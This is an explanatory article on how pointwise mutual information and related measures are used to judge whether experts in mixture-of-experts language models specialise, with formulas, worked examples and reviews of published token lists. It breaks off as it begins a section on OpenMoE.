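# Measuring expert specialisation in language models with pointwise mutual information

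## Experts, routers and what it means to specialise

In a mixture-of-experts language model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each piece of text. A small component called the router chooses which ones to run. Researchers proposed mixtures of experts in the early 1990s, and *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) introduced the sparse version used today, in which most experts are not run for any given input. Most of the largest open models now use this design because it lets a model's total size grow much faster than the computation needed to process each word.

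The word "expert" suggests a division of labour, with perhaps one expert for chemistry and another for French. Researchers disagree about whether trained models divide the work this way, partly because they measure different things. One measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a token goes to an expert with how often it would go there by chance. Ranking tokens by PMI gives each expert a list of its most characteristic tokens. Judging what such a list is evidence of requires knowing what happens inside the mixture-of-experts layer.

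### From text to hidden states

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has 151,669 entries in Alibaba's Qwen3 models (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025) and 201,088 in OpenAI's gpt-oss models (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). A vocabulary entry such as "would" is a token type, and each appearance of it in a text is a token occurrence. A long novel may contain thousands of occurrences of "would".

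The model turns each occurrence into a vector, a row of 2,880 numbers in both gpt-oss models, and passes it through a series of layers. The vector at a given layer is called the hidden state. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) explains that each part adds an update to the vector, forming a running sum called the residual stream, and that after the last layer a final matrix turns this sum into a score for every vocabulary entry as the possible next token.

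The hidden state initially depends only on the token type and picks up context as it passes through the layers. Two occurrences of "would" enter the first layer with identical vectors and leave it with different ones. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts usually replace the feed-forward block, which comes after attention, so even the first router receives a vector that already contains a little context.

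### One layer, step by step

Take a layer with E experts and a hidden state h. The router is usually a linear map, a matrix W with one row per expert. Multiplying h by this matrix gives E scores, one for each expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest, a procedure called top-k routing. It then converts the surviving scores into gating weights, runs the k selected experts on h, multiplies each output by its gating weight and adds the results:

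$$s = Wh, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in S(h)} g_i(h)\, F_i(h)$$

Here S(h) is the set of k selected experts, F_i(h) is the output of expert i, and g_i(h) is its gating weight. In the gpt-oss models the gating weights come from a softmax over the selected experts only:

$$g_i(h) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S(h)} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The layer selects the experts that scored 2 and 1 and takes a softmax over those two scores, which gives gating weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Other models take the softmax over all the experts before selecting, so the same two get 0.61 and 0.22 unless the model rescales them, and some use a function other than softmax. In all of these designs, the router computes the scores from the hidden state alone, before any expert has run. Any match between the tokens an expert receives and the work it does must therefore come from training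 the router and experts together.

An expert is usually a small feed-forward block. It maps the hidden state to an intermediate vector, whose entries are the expert's neurons, and maps that vector back to the size of the hidden state. Attention heads can be experts too. In *Mixture of Attention Heads*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) built translation models in which a router selects heads for each token, 16 out of 32 in the larger version. Each head has its own query and output matrices, but all heads share the key and value matrices, which reduces computation. Routing attention heads has not become standard. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one model, JetMoE, that routes both attention and feed-forward blocks, and lists routed attention among the designs on which the field has not agreed.

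Current models differ a good deal in how many experts they have and how few they use. The figures below come from the developers' own documents, with two additions. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives the parameter counts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the model card *Kimi K3* gives those for Moonshot's largest model of the group. The DeepSeek row follows the Chinese laboratory's technical report on its V4 models (DeepSeek, 2026).

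| Model | Experts per layer (E) | Selected (k) | k/E | Layers | Parameters, total / active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 24 | 20.9 billion / 3.6 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 3.1% | 36 | 116.8 billion / 5.1 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 48 | 30.5 billion / 3.3 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 61 | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion |
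| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 93 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion |

Every layer has its own experts and its own router, so expert 5 in one layer is unrelated to expert 5 in the next. The router selects several experts for each token, so the number of possible combinations is far larger than E. There are about 36,000 possible sets of four in a gpt-oss-20b layer and about 1.4 trillion sets of eight in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer. Qwen3 has no shared experts, but DeepSeek-V4 has one per layer in addition to its routed experts. The shared expert processes every token, so it cannot be used more for some tokens than for others.

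### Load balancing

Without correction, a router tends to collapse onto a few experts. Those experts get most of the training updates and improve faster than the others, so their scores rise further. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* reports that models trained without any correction performed much worse. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives both this collapse and a hardware constraint as reasons to balance the load. Developers spread the experts over many processors, so an overloaded expert slows down the whole forward pass.

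The usual correction is a load-balancing loss, an extra term that training tries to make small:

$$L = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i P_i$$

The load f_i is the share of token occurrences that expert i receives, and P_i is the average probability that the router assigns to that expert. With 32 experts and k equal to 4, the loss is 4 when loads and probabilities are even, and 32 when four experts receive all the load and probability. The load is a count, so it has no gradient, and training acts through P_i. The loss pushes an expert's probability down harder when its load is heavier.

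A newer method balances the load without the auxiliary loss. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) gives each expert a bias that shifts its score when the router selects experts, and adjusts the bias during training so that overloaded experts are less likely to be selected. In models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, this method spread the load more evenly and gave better performance than the loss did. DeepSeek-V4 uses this method and adds a very weak loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

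Load balance measures how many tokens each expert receives, not which ones, so a well-balanced layer may have no specialised experts. A router that assigned tokens at random would also balance the load, but every expert would then see the same mixture of text, and nothing in that text would lead it to learn anything different from the others.

Pressure for balance can work against specialisation. Qiu and colleagues noticed that most training software computes the balancing loss within a micro-batch, the handful of sequences that one processor handles at a time, and these often come from a single domain. If they are all code, the loss pushes the router to spread code evenly over all the experts. The team instead computed the loads over the global batch, which mixes many domains, so an expert could take a large share of the code as long as it took less of something else. Under micro-batch balancing,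 no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics text, and the experts' loads on literature were nearly equal. Under global balancing, many experts handled more than 20% of the tokens in mathematics text.

The global batch improved language modelling mainly because its text was more varied, rather than because it contained more tokens. When the team drew random samples the size of a micro-batch from the global batch, these samples kept almost all of the gain. Their perplexity, or average prediction error, was 8.041, against 8.038 for the full global batch and 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches. Qwen3's developers adopted the global version "to encourage expert specialization".

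Some developers train directly for differences between experts. One loss, which *Function Over Form* (2026) includes among its baselines, penalises similarity between the rows of the router matrix. But Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that the rows can be at right angles both to each other and to the main directions in which hidden states vary, in which case the router's output would barely depend on its input.

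### Four meanings of "specialised"

People use the word for at least four properties, and an expert can have some of them without the others.

An expert may receive particular token types. The purest case is a layer with no learned router. In the first three mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function uses an arbitrary rule to assign each token to experts based on its identity number. Every occurrence of "would" reaches the same six experts, whatever the sentence. Token lists for these layers would be as clean as such lists can get, and they would reflect a rule that DeepSeek fixed in advance. The experts may well learn something useful about the types they receive, but the lists could not show what they learn.

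An expert may also specialise in particular contexts or domains, such as code, medical text or the inside of a quotation. Qiu and colleagues measured this by counting how often each expert handled mathematics. This kind of specialisation is easy to confuse with a preference for token types. An expert that often receives "def" and "self" will look like a specialist in Python, because those tokens are common in Python code. One way to separate the two is to hold the token fixed and change its context. Wang and colleagues put "apple" into an everyday context and a programming context in gpt-oss-20b, and found that the experts selected in the two contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones. Preferences for token types and for contexts are both forms of routing specialisation, which is how far the tokens sent to an expert differ from those the whole layer receives.

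An expert can receive a distinct set of tokens without computing anything distinct. If we copied the weights of one expert into all 32 places in a layer and ran the same text again, that layer's router would get the same hidden states and sort them in the same way. Every expert's token list would stay the same, but all 32 experts would compute the same function. Real models can start out close to this when developers use sparse upcycling, a method that builds the experts from copies of one ordinary feed-forward block. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why the experts in Mistral's model show so little specialisation.

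Selection can also overstate what an expert does. Herbst and colleagues note that a selected expert may output something close to zero, so they measure an expert's activity by the length of its output vector multiplied by its gating weight. To compare what experts do, they look at which vocabulary entries each expert's output makes more likely. Functional specialisation is how far these entries differ from those the layer as a whole promotes.

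Finally, an expert may be needed for particular outputs, so that removing it makes the model worse at producing them. An expert can compute something distinct without being needed in this way, because another component may supply the same information or later layers may not use it. The direct test is to remove the expert. DeepSeek's developers used this test on an earlier model, V3. They removed the most-used experts and, as Wang and colleagues describe it, treated greater damage as a sign that the experts were less redundant.

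These properties need different evidence. A record of which experts received each token is enough to study specialisation by token type, and also by domain if the source of the text is known. Showing that experts compute different things requires examining their outputs, and showing that an expert is necessary requires an intervention. PMI between tokens and experts uses only the routing record.

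### Why anyone wants to know

If experts have functions that can be described, models become easier to audit. An auditor could examine a few thousand experts instead of millions of neurons, and a developer could repair a fault by changing a handful of experts. Herbst and colleagues see this potential in their results, but also the risk that someone uses the same descriptions to find and disable safety behaviour. They recommend treating any short label for an expert as tentative until removal tests support it.

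Which meaning of "specialised" holds matters even more for pruning, which deletes parts of a model to save memory. Deleting an expert because its token list looks irrelevant is safe only if the list reflects what the expert is needed for, and it may not. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found neurons specific to a domain scattered through experts that serve several domains. They therefore pruned individual neurons across all the experts. With three quarters of the neurons left, six models kept on average 91 to 98% of their performance. On one of them, GLM-4.7-Flash, neuron pruning beat a method that removes whole experts by 2.9 points over eleven tasks.

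Steering is a third use. Wang and colleagues cite work that identifies the experts a model tends to select for particular languages and uses them to improve its handling of languages with little training text. They also cite security research indicating that anyone who can observe which experts a model selects may be able to recover much of what the user typed.

There are three main views of what experts specialise in. The first is that they specialise in tokens, so the routing of a word like "would" depends mostly on the word itself. The second, which Herbst and colleagues defend in its fine-grained form, is that experts specialise in tasks or domains, such as closing a bracket in LaTeX, a typesetting language. On this view, a list of the tokens an expert receives may not reveal its specialism. Wang and colleagues argue for a third view, that routing follows the geometry of hidden states,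 so vectors that lie close together go to the same experts whether or not humans have a name for what they share.

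## How PMI between tokens and experts is calculated

The information theorist Robert Fano introduced pointwise mutual information (PMI) in *Transmission of Information* (1961). According to the University of Sheffield linguist Seth Mehl, Fano compared the probability of one event given another with that event's overall probability, and called the quantity "mutual information". The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* explains that "mutual information" now means the average of this quantity over all pairs of events, while the score of a single pair is called pointwise mutual information.

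### From word pairs to experts

Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (1990), used PMI to find words that go together. Psychologists had collected such associations by asking a few thousand people to write down a word in response to each of 200 prompts, which was slow and expensive. Church and Hanks instead counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words in news text.

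Their figures for "doctors" show why they did not rank word pairs by count alone. In 15 million words of Associated Press text from 1987, "a" came shortly before "doctors" 41 times, and "nurses" came shortly after it 30 times. But "a" occurred 284,690 times and "nurses" only 241 times, so chance accounts for most of the pairs with "a". The PMI with "doctors" is 0.95 bits for "a" and 10.7 bits for "nurses".

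To apply the measure to a mixture-of-experts layer, replace one of the two words with an expert. Zhang and colleagues did this for their routed attention heads, citing Church and Hanks. For a token type x and an expert e,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,e)=\log_2\frac{p(x,e)}{p(x)\,p(e)}=\log_2\frac{p(e\mid x)}{p(e)}$$

Here p(x) is the share of positions in the text that hold token x, and p(e) is the share that the router sends to expert e, which is the expert's load. The joint probability p(x,e) is the share of positions that hold x and are sent to e. If the token and the expert were independent, p(x,e) would equal p(x)p(e), so the fraction p(x,e) / (p(x)p(e)) is how many times as often they occur together as chance predicts. Since p(x,e) equals p(x)p(e|x), where p(e|x) is the share of x's occurrences that go to e, the fraction simplifies to p(e|x) / p(e).

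With a base-2 logarithm, the score is in bits, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. A score of 0 means that the expert receives the token as often as expected by chance, 1 means twice as often, and −1 means half as often. Zhang and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm, which changes the numbers but not the order of the tokens. Data miners call this plain ratio "interest", according to Williams (2022) in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*. In drug safety it is called the "relative reporting ratio", and it compares how often an adverse reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in all reports.

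Mehl argues that using all the words of a text as the baseline inflates PMI between words, because most positions in a sentence could not have held the word in question. This objection does not apply to experts, because a learned router scores every expert at every position, so any expert could be selected at any position.

### From a routing record to a ranked list

For one layer, the calculation goes as follows.

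1. Run a body of text through the model. At every position, save the token type and the k experts that the router selects.
2. Count n(x,e), the number of occurrences of token type x that went to expert e. Count also n(x), all occurrences of x; n(e), all positions that went to e; and T, all positions in the text.
3. Divide each count by T to get the probabilities. After cancelling, the score is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,e)=\log_2\frac{n(x,e)\,T}{n(x)\,n(e)}$$

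4. For each expert, sort the token types by this score and keep the top of the list.

Each layer needs its own table of counts. For gpt-oss-20b, the table has 201,088 rows and 32 columns, or about 6.4 million cells. Ten million tokens of text would give 40 million selections in each layer, or about six per cell on average. But token frequencies are so uneven that most cells would hold far fewer.

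When a token never goes to an expert, the count is zero and the PMI is minus infinity. This doesn't affect the top of a ranked list. Researchers who need a finite number often use positive PMI, which replaces every negative score with zero. The textbook appendix gives a second reason to do this for words, which is that negative scores are unreliable unless the corpus is enormous. Two words that each occur ten times per million should appear together by chance about once in ten billion word pairs, so finding no such pair proves little. With experts the expected counts are much higher. A token that occurs ten times per million would appear 100 times in ten million words, and an expert with a load of 12.5% should receive 12 or 13 of these. Receiving none would be good evidence that the router sends the token elsewhere.

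The counts also depend on which token is recorded at each position. The obvious choice is the input token. *OLMoE* (2024), which describes an open model with 64 experts per layer, also counts by the next token, either the one in the text or the one the model predicts. The procedure is the same, but the lists then describe what the model is about to output when it uses an expert.

Sorting one expert's tokens by PMI gives the same order as sorting them by p(e|x), because p(e) is the same for all of them. *OLMoE* uses a score of this kind, called vocabulary specialisation, which is the share of a token type's routings that go to a particular expert. Dividing by p(e) matters when comparing experts. Suppose a token goes to a busy expert 60% of the time and to a quiet one 30% of the time, and their loads are 50% and 10%. The busy expert gets the larger share of the token's routings, but the token's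 PMI is higher with the quiet expert, at 1.58 bits against 0.26.

Sorting by raw count instead of PMI favours common tokens. *Self-Routing* (2026) assigned each of about 4.5 million positions of web text to its highest-scoring expert and listed the 20 tokens that each expert received most often. The patterns it found include punctuation, function words and numbers. Any expert with a sizeable load will receive many commas, so two experts' lists can share many entries even if the router treats the experts quite differently. PMI corrects for token frequency, but it can put very rare tokens at the top of the list.

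### Counting positions or counting slots

Top-k routing sends each position to k experts, so a text with T positions fills kT slots in a layer. Researchers differ on whether to count positions or slots. In *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divide by the number of positions when they look for experts associated with markers of reasoning, while Zhang and colleagues plot loads as shares of slots.

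PMI comes out the same either way. In slots, the joint probability is n(x,e)/kT and the expert's probability is n(e)/kT, so both are smaller by a factor of k. The token's probability does not change, because each of its n(x) occurrences fills k of the kT slots. The two factors of k cancel:

$$\log_2\frac{n(x,e)/kT}{\big(n(x)/T\big)\,\big(n(e)/kT\big)}=\log_2\frac{n(x,e)\,T}{n(x)\,n(e)}$$

An expert's load looks very different as a share of slots than as a share of tokens, and it is easy to misread one as the other. Zhang and colleagues write that in the fourth encoder layer of their larger translation model, the busiest expert receives 5% of the tokens and the least used 1%. But the model selects 16 of 32 experts for each token, so the average expert must receive half of all tokens. The reported percentages must therefore be shares of slots. Multiplying them by 16 gives loads of roughly 80%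 and 16% of tokens.

### The ceiling

PMI between a token and an expert has a maximum, and it is often low. An expert can receive at most all of a token's occurrences, so p(e|x) cannot exceed 1 and

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,e)\le\log_2\frac{1}{p(e)}$$

Williams gives the general form of this bound, in which PMI cannot exceed the logarithm of 1/p for either of the two events. The bound is very high for two rare words. For a token and an expert, the expert is almost always the more common event, so its load sets the bound. When the load is even, each expert in the layer receives a share k/E of the positions, and the bound is log2(E/k).

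| Model | Selected experts | Even load | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, larger model | 16 of 32 | 50% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 | 3.1% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 of 256 | 3.1% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 1.8% | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 384 | 1.6% | 6 |

Counting slots also gives a ceiling of log2(E/k) for an expert with an even load. Such an expert fills one slot in E overall, and it can fill at most 1/k of a token's slots because the k slots at each position always go to k different experts. The ceiling would be log2(E) only if one expert could fill all of a token's slots.

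A PMI score therefore means little without the expert's load. A PMI of 1 bit is the highest possible score for an expert with a 50% load. For an expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a 1.6% load, the same score means that the token goes to that expert about 3% of the time. Rules of thumb from linguistics also don't apply to experts. Church and Hanks found that word pairs with scores above 3 tended to be interesting, but their method of counting pairs within a window added about 2 bits to every score. If loads were even in gpt-oss-20b, no token could score above 3.

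Even within a layer, a lightly used expert has a higher PMI ceiling than a heavily used one. In Zhang and colleagues' fourth encoder layer, the ceiling is about 0.3 bits for the most used expert and 2.6 bits for the least used. Ranking all token-expert pairs in that layer together would put the lightly used experts at the top, largely because of their loads.

Williams separates the strength of an association from the effect of event frequency by using the odds ratio, which stays the same when the two events become more or less common overall. With the odds ratio fixed at 16, PMI is 0.68 bits when each event has a probability of 0.5 and 3.96 bits when each has a probability of 0.001.

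### Normalised PMI

The computational linguist Gerlof Bouma proposed a correction in 2009, normalised PMI or nPMI:

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(x,e)=\frac{\mathrm{PMI}(x,e)}{-\log_2 p(x,e)}$$

The denominator is the largest PMI that a pair with this joint probability could have. A token cannot occur with an expert more often than it occurs at all, so p(x) is at least p(x,e), and the same is true of p(e). The product p(x)p(e) is therefore at least p(x,e) squared, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/p(x,e). *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) describes dividing by this maximum as one way to bound the score from above.

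The result lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the token and the expert occur only together, 0 when they are independent, and it approaches −1 as their joint probability goes to zero. The correction was partly meant to set a fixed upper limit. It was also meant to reduce the influence of rare words, as *Two Roads Diverged* (2016) explains in its study of word networks on Twitter.

In practice, a token's nPMI with an expert cannot reach the upper limit of 1. That would require the expert to receive that token and nothing else, so for an expert with a 25% load, a single token type would have to make up a quarter of the text. A real token's nPMI is highest when the token goes to the expert every time, and it then equals log2(1/p(e)) divided by log2(1/p(x)). With a 25% load, that is 0.49 for a type that makes up 6% of the text, 0.25 for one that makes up 0.4%, and 0.15 for one that occurs once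 in 10,000 positions. All three have the same PMI of 2 bits, because the router always sends them to the expert. So nPMI still depends on frequency, but in the other direction: when two tokens have the same positive PMI, the more common one has the higher nPMI.

Counting slots instead of positions divides p(x,e) by k, which adds log2(k) to the nPMI denominator and leaves the numerator unchanged. With eight experts per token, the denominator grows by 3 bits. Every nPMI moves towards zero, and common tokens lose a larger fraction of their score because their denominators were smaller. Two tokens with close scores can therefore swap ranks. nPMI values are comparable only when they use the same counting convention.

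### A worked example

In this example, a layer has 8 experts, and the router selects 2 of them for each token in a text of 10,000 positions. If the load is even, each expert receives 2,500 positions, so p(e) is 0.25 and PMI can be at most 2 bits. The counts below are invented, but the tokens "would" and "Jesolo" come from published lists. *OpenMoE* (2024) found "would" among one expert's top tokens, along with "can" and "will". "Jesolo", an Italian seaside town, is on one of the lists of Zhang and colleagues.

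| Token | Occurrences | Sent to the expert | PMI (bits) | nPMI | p(x,e) × PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| would | 40 | 36 | 1.85 | 0.23 | 0.0067 |
| the | 600 | 180 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.0047 |
| Jesolo | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.0002 |

For "would", p(e|x) is 36/40, or 0.9. Dividing this by p(e), which is 0.25, gives 3.6, and the base-2 logarithm of 3.6 gives a PMI of 1.85. The joint probability is 36/10,000, or 0.0036, and its negative base-2 logarithm is 8.12. Dividing 1.85 by 8.12 gives an nPMI of 0.23.

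"Jesolo" has the highest PMI with the expert, followed by "would" and then "the". "Jesolo" occurs only once, and that occurrence went to the expert, so its PMI is the maximum possible, even though random routing would have sent it there one time in four. The same occurrence also went to a second expert, so "Jesolo" has the maximum score for two of the eight experts.

The token "would" has the highest nPMI, ahead of "Jesolo" and "the". The expert is selected for "would" 36 times, which outweighs its slightly lower share compared with "Jesolo". nPMI favours common tokens even more than this example suggests. If the expert received 327 of the 600 occurrences of "the", or 55%, "the" would have the same nPMI as "would", even though the expert receives 90% of the occurrences of "would".

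The last column multiplies PMI by the joint probability, which ranks the tokens "would", "the", "Jesolo". Williams mentions this weighting as one way to offset the high scores of rare events. "The" overtakes "Jesolo" because a slight preference over 180 selections outweighs a complete preference over one. Raw counts would put "the" first.

Which of these orders to use depends on the question. PMI and p(e|x) are suited to studying how the router treats a given token. The weighted score is better for finding which tokens make the mix routed to the expert unusual, and it leads to a measure for the expert as a whole.

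### Averages for experts and layers

PMI has a third form, log2 of p(x|e)/p(x), where p(x|e) is the share of the expert's intake that consists of token x. Averaging this over everything the expert receives gives

$$D(e)=\sum_x p(x\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{p(x\mid e)}{p(x)}$$

This average, D(e), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the expert's token distribution from that of the whole layer. It is zero when the expert receives the same mixture of tokens as the layer, and it grows as the two mixtures differ more. Individual terms can be negative, because some tokens go to the expert less often than expected by chance, but their sum cannot be. The upper bound on PMI also applies to the average, so D(e) cannot exceed 2 bits in the worked example.

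A token contributes its PMI times its share of the expert's intake. "Would" makes up 36 of the expert's 2,500 positions and contributes 0.027 bits, while "the" contributes 0.019 and "Jesolo" 0.0008. Ten tokens like "Jesolo" would fill the expert's top-ten list but together contribute only 0.008 bits. An expert can therefore have a top-ten list of maximum scores even if its overall intake is almost the same as the other experts'.

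Averaging D(e) over the experts, with each expert weighted by its share of slots, gives the mutual information between tokens and experts in the layer:

$$I(X;E)=\sum_e q(e)\,D(e)$$

Here q(e) is expert e's share of slots. Loads measured in positions must be divided by k before they can be used as weights, because they add up to k instead of 1. *Mutual information* (Latham and Roudi, 2009) describes the quantity as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. In the worked example, picking a slot at random leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about which of the eight experts fills it. Knowing the token can remove at most 2 of those bits, which is again log2(E/k), because every token goes to two experts and the slot could belong to either.

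A layer reaches this maximum when the token type alone determines the routing and the load is even. The hash-routed layers of DeepSeek-V4 meet the first condition by design, so those in the Pro version would score 6 bits if their loads were even. In a layer with a learned router, the distance from the maximum indicates how much of the routing depends on something other than the token type.

Some researchers report a normalised version as a single score for a model. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared two kinds of router by the normalised mutual information between tokens and experts, and found nearly equal scores. It also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the experts' token distributions. This averaged 0.808 for one router and 0.805 for the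 other, a gap within the variation between training runs.

Different ways of normalising mutual information give very different scores. Bouma's version divides it by the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about the token and the expert together. Suppose the tokens in the worked example have an entropy of 9 bits. If the token type fully determined the pair of experts, the mutual information would be 2 bits and the joint entropy 10, giving a score of only 0.2. Dividing by the entropy of the experts, 3 bits, would give 0.67 for the same layer. Neither score reaches 1, even though the routing in this case depends on the token as much as it can.

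*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) computes mutual information between experts and linguistic categories instead of token types. It adds up the router's probabilities for each expert rather than counting selections, so an expert that narrowly misses the top k still contributes to the total. With eight experts, this raises the maximum mutual information from 2 bits to 3, because a router can put nearly all its probability on one expert even when the layer runs several. The maximum is lower if the categories carry less information than that. Two equally common categories, for example, can give at most 1 bit.

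Herbst and colleagues use a routing specialisation score similar to D(e), but it measures how far an expert's distribution over clusters of tokens, rather than individual tokens, diverges from the layer's. Clustering can lower the Kullback-Leibler divergence but not raise it, because it hides an expert's preferences among tokens in the same cluster. Their baseline is the unweighted average of the experts' distributions, whereas the PMI baseline, p(x), weights each expert by its load. The two baselines match when loads are even. They use the same formula for functional specialisation, but with the tokens an expert promotes instead of those it receives.

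## The view that experts sort tokens by type

On the first view, a router behaves much like a lookup table. It sends "would" to one set of experts and a comma to another, and the rest of the sentence has little effect on that choice.

The design of these models gives some reason to expect experts to sort tokens by type. Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a linear router can still read the token type from it in later layers. The type also helps with prediction, because the words that can follow "said" differ from those that can follow "billion". An expert that receives only verbs of speech can learn what follows them without interference from learning what follows number words. The type is available from the first step of training, before the attention layers have learned to bring in context that is useful for routing.

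### Early token tables

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* contains an early table of this kind. Its English-to-French translation model had 2,048 experts in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence. For three of these experts, the team sorted the positions in a training batch by gating weight and printed the words around the top ones. The list for expert 381 includes "researchers", "innovation" and the start of "scientist", and the list for expert 2004 includes "rapidly", "swift" and "fastest". Expert 752 fits the view less well. Its top positions all hold the word "a", but mostly in phrases such as "plays a central" and "taken a leading", whereas routing by type alone would have given every "a" the same score.

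*BASE Layers* (2021) comes closer to a pure case. Its model has a single expert layer, in the middle of the network, which sends each token to one of 128 experts. For 21 of these experts, the team listed the five tokens that most often came just before the word the model had to predict. The lists include "year, years, billion, million, tonnes", "his, 's, its, their, our", and "said, says, means, noting, out". The team suggested that processing the tokens in a list together helps because they may have similar distributions over the next token. It concluded that the model assigns experts mainly on "fairly superficial signals" and that simpler routing might work as well. But the 21 experts were a selection, and according to the table's caption, the choice of many other experts depends on longer context.

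The model in *ST-MoE* (2022) has an encoder and a decoder, each with six expert layers of 32 experts. The researchers ran a batch of text through it and recorded which experts received each token. In the encoder, they found experts for punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names and numbers, and one for words describing colour and position, such as "dark", "upper" and "inner". Experts for punctuation and for articles appeared as late as layer 6. The researchers selected these examples, and many others showed no clear pattern.

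The decoder experts showed no such preferences. The team tested this with sentinel tokens, which mark gaps in the text that the model must fill, by measuring the entropy of their distribution over the experts. Entropy was 2.2 in the first encoder layer and 1.2 in the sixth, but 3.4 in every decoder layer, close to the 3.5 that a perfectly even spread would give. These values use natural logarithms, so 1.2 is equivalent to an even spread over about three experts and 3.4 to an even spread over about 30.

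Most current language models have only a decoder, so this result could have discredited the view, but the team attributed it to its training set-up. The decoder routed tokens in groups of 456, compared with 2,048 in the encoder, and a large share of those tokens were sentinels, so each group had too little variety to sort. Later decoder-only models did sort tokens by type, which suggests that the explanation was at least partly right.

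Even where the lists are clean, "type" can be too narrow a word for what their tokens share. In a multilingual version of the same model, one expert took both "for" and its French equivalent "pour", which are different vocabulary entries that serve the same grammatical function. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022), which collected the three sets of tables, cautions that in all of them the vectors reaching an expert already carry some context, so a list of tokens alone describes the input too narrowly.

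### The PMI lists of 2022

Zhang and colleagues replaced hand-picked examples and raw counts with PMI. Their experts are attention heads. A head compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, uses the resulting weights to average the values, and maps the average back to the size of the hidden state.

These experts share keys and values but not queries, so the choice of expert affects which other words the layer draws on at that position. If an expert's list has place names at the top, the router tends to choose that expert at place names, but the information the expert retrieves may come from anywhere in the sentence.

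The team trained the models on standard English-German and English-French translation data from 2014. On English-German, the large model with routing scored 29.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 28.4 for the original large Transformer. It also needed about 40% fewer arithmetic operations.

The team ranked tokens by their PMI with each expert in the first encoder layer, then listed the top five for six experts under labels it chose.

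| Expert | Label | Top tokens by PMI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tech. | DSL, JPEG, Module, DSLR, screen |
| 7 | Computer | Outlook, Excel, IO, emails, monitors |
| 10 | Location | Costasur, Kaliningrad, Freiburg, Brava, Jesolo |
| 23 | Name | Marx, Jarzembowski, Reding, Donald, Socrates |
| 24 | Reaction | supportive, misunderstanding, advocating, confirming, excitement |
| 29 | adv. | likely, tastefully, environmentally, heavily, certainly |

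The router learned to group these words from translation alone, without labels for categories such as place or adverb, and most of the words have little spelling in common. The lists are good evidence that the first layer's routing depends heavily on the word, and that words of one kind tend to share experts.

These lists are weak evidence for any more general claim. The table covers six of the 32 experts, and the team does not explain how it chose them. The team also does not name the text behind the counts or state a minimum count, so a token could be on a list after very few occurrences. The lists come from a version with 512-dimensional heads, while the large model in the results tables has 256-dimensional heads, though both select 16 of 32 experts.

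The high value of k limits how strong an association the lists can show. In the fourth layer, the PMI ceiling is only about 0.3 bits for the busiest expert and 2.6 bits for the least used. Most of the others fill 2 to 4% of the slots, so they process 32 to 64% of all positions and their ceilings range from 1.64 down to 0.64 bits.

The paper describes the loads in other layers as similarly balanced. If the "Location" expert in the first layer fills 3% of the slots, it processes 48% of the text, so "Jesolo" can go there at most about twice as often as an average token. Place names make up only a small part of ordinary text, so nearly everything this expert handles is something else. Its label describes the words it is most reliably chosen for and is a poor guide to its typical input.

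The team also looked at the other encoder layers but found it hard to see clear patterns there. It printed no lists for those layers and reported no measure of how unclear the patterns were. The direction in which patterns weaken across layers differs between models. In *Self-Routing*, the lists for the early layers are noisier, and stable patterns appear from the middle layers onward.

### OpenMoE and routing by token identity

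*OpenMoE* turned such observations into a general claim. The team trained several decoder-only models, including one with 8 billion parameters that selects two of 32 experts in each expert layer. The team then divided text in different ways and checked each time whether the experts' loads changed.

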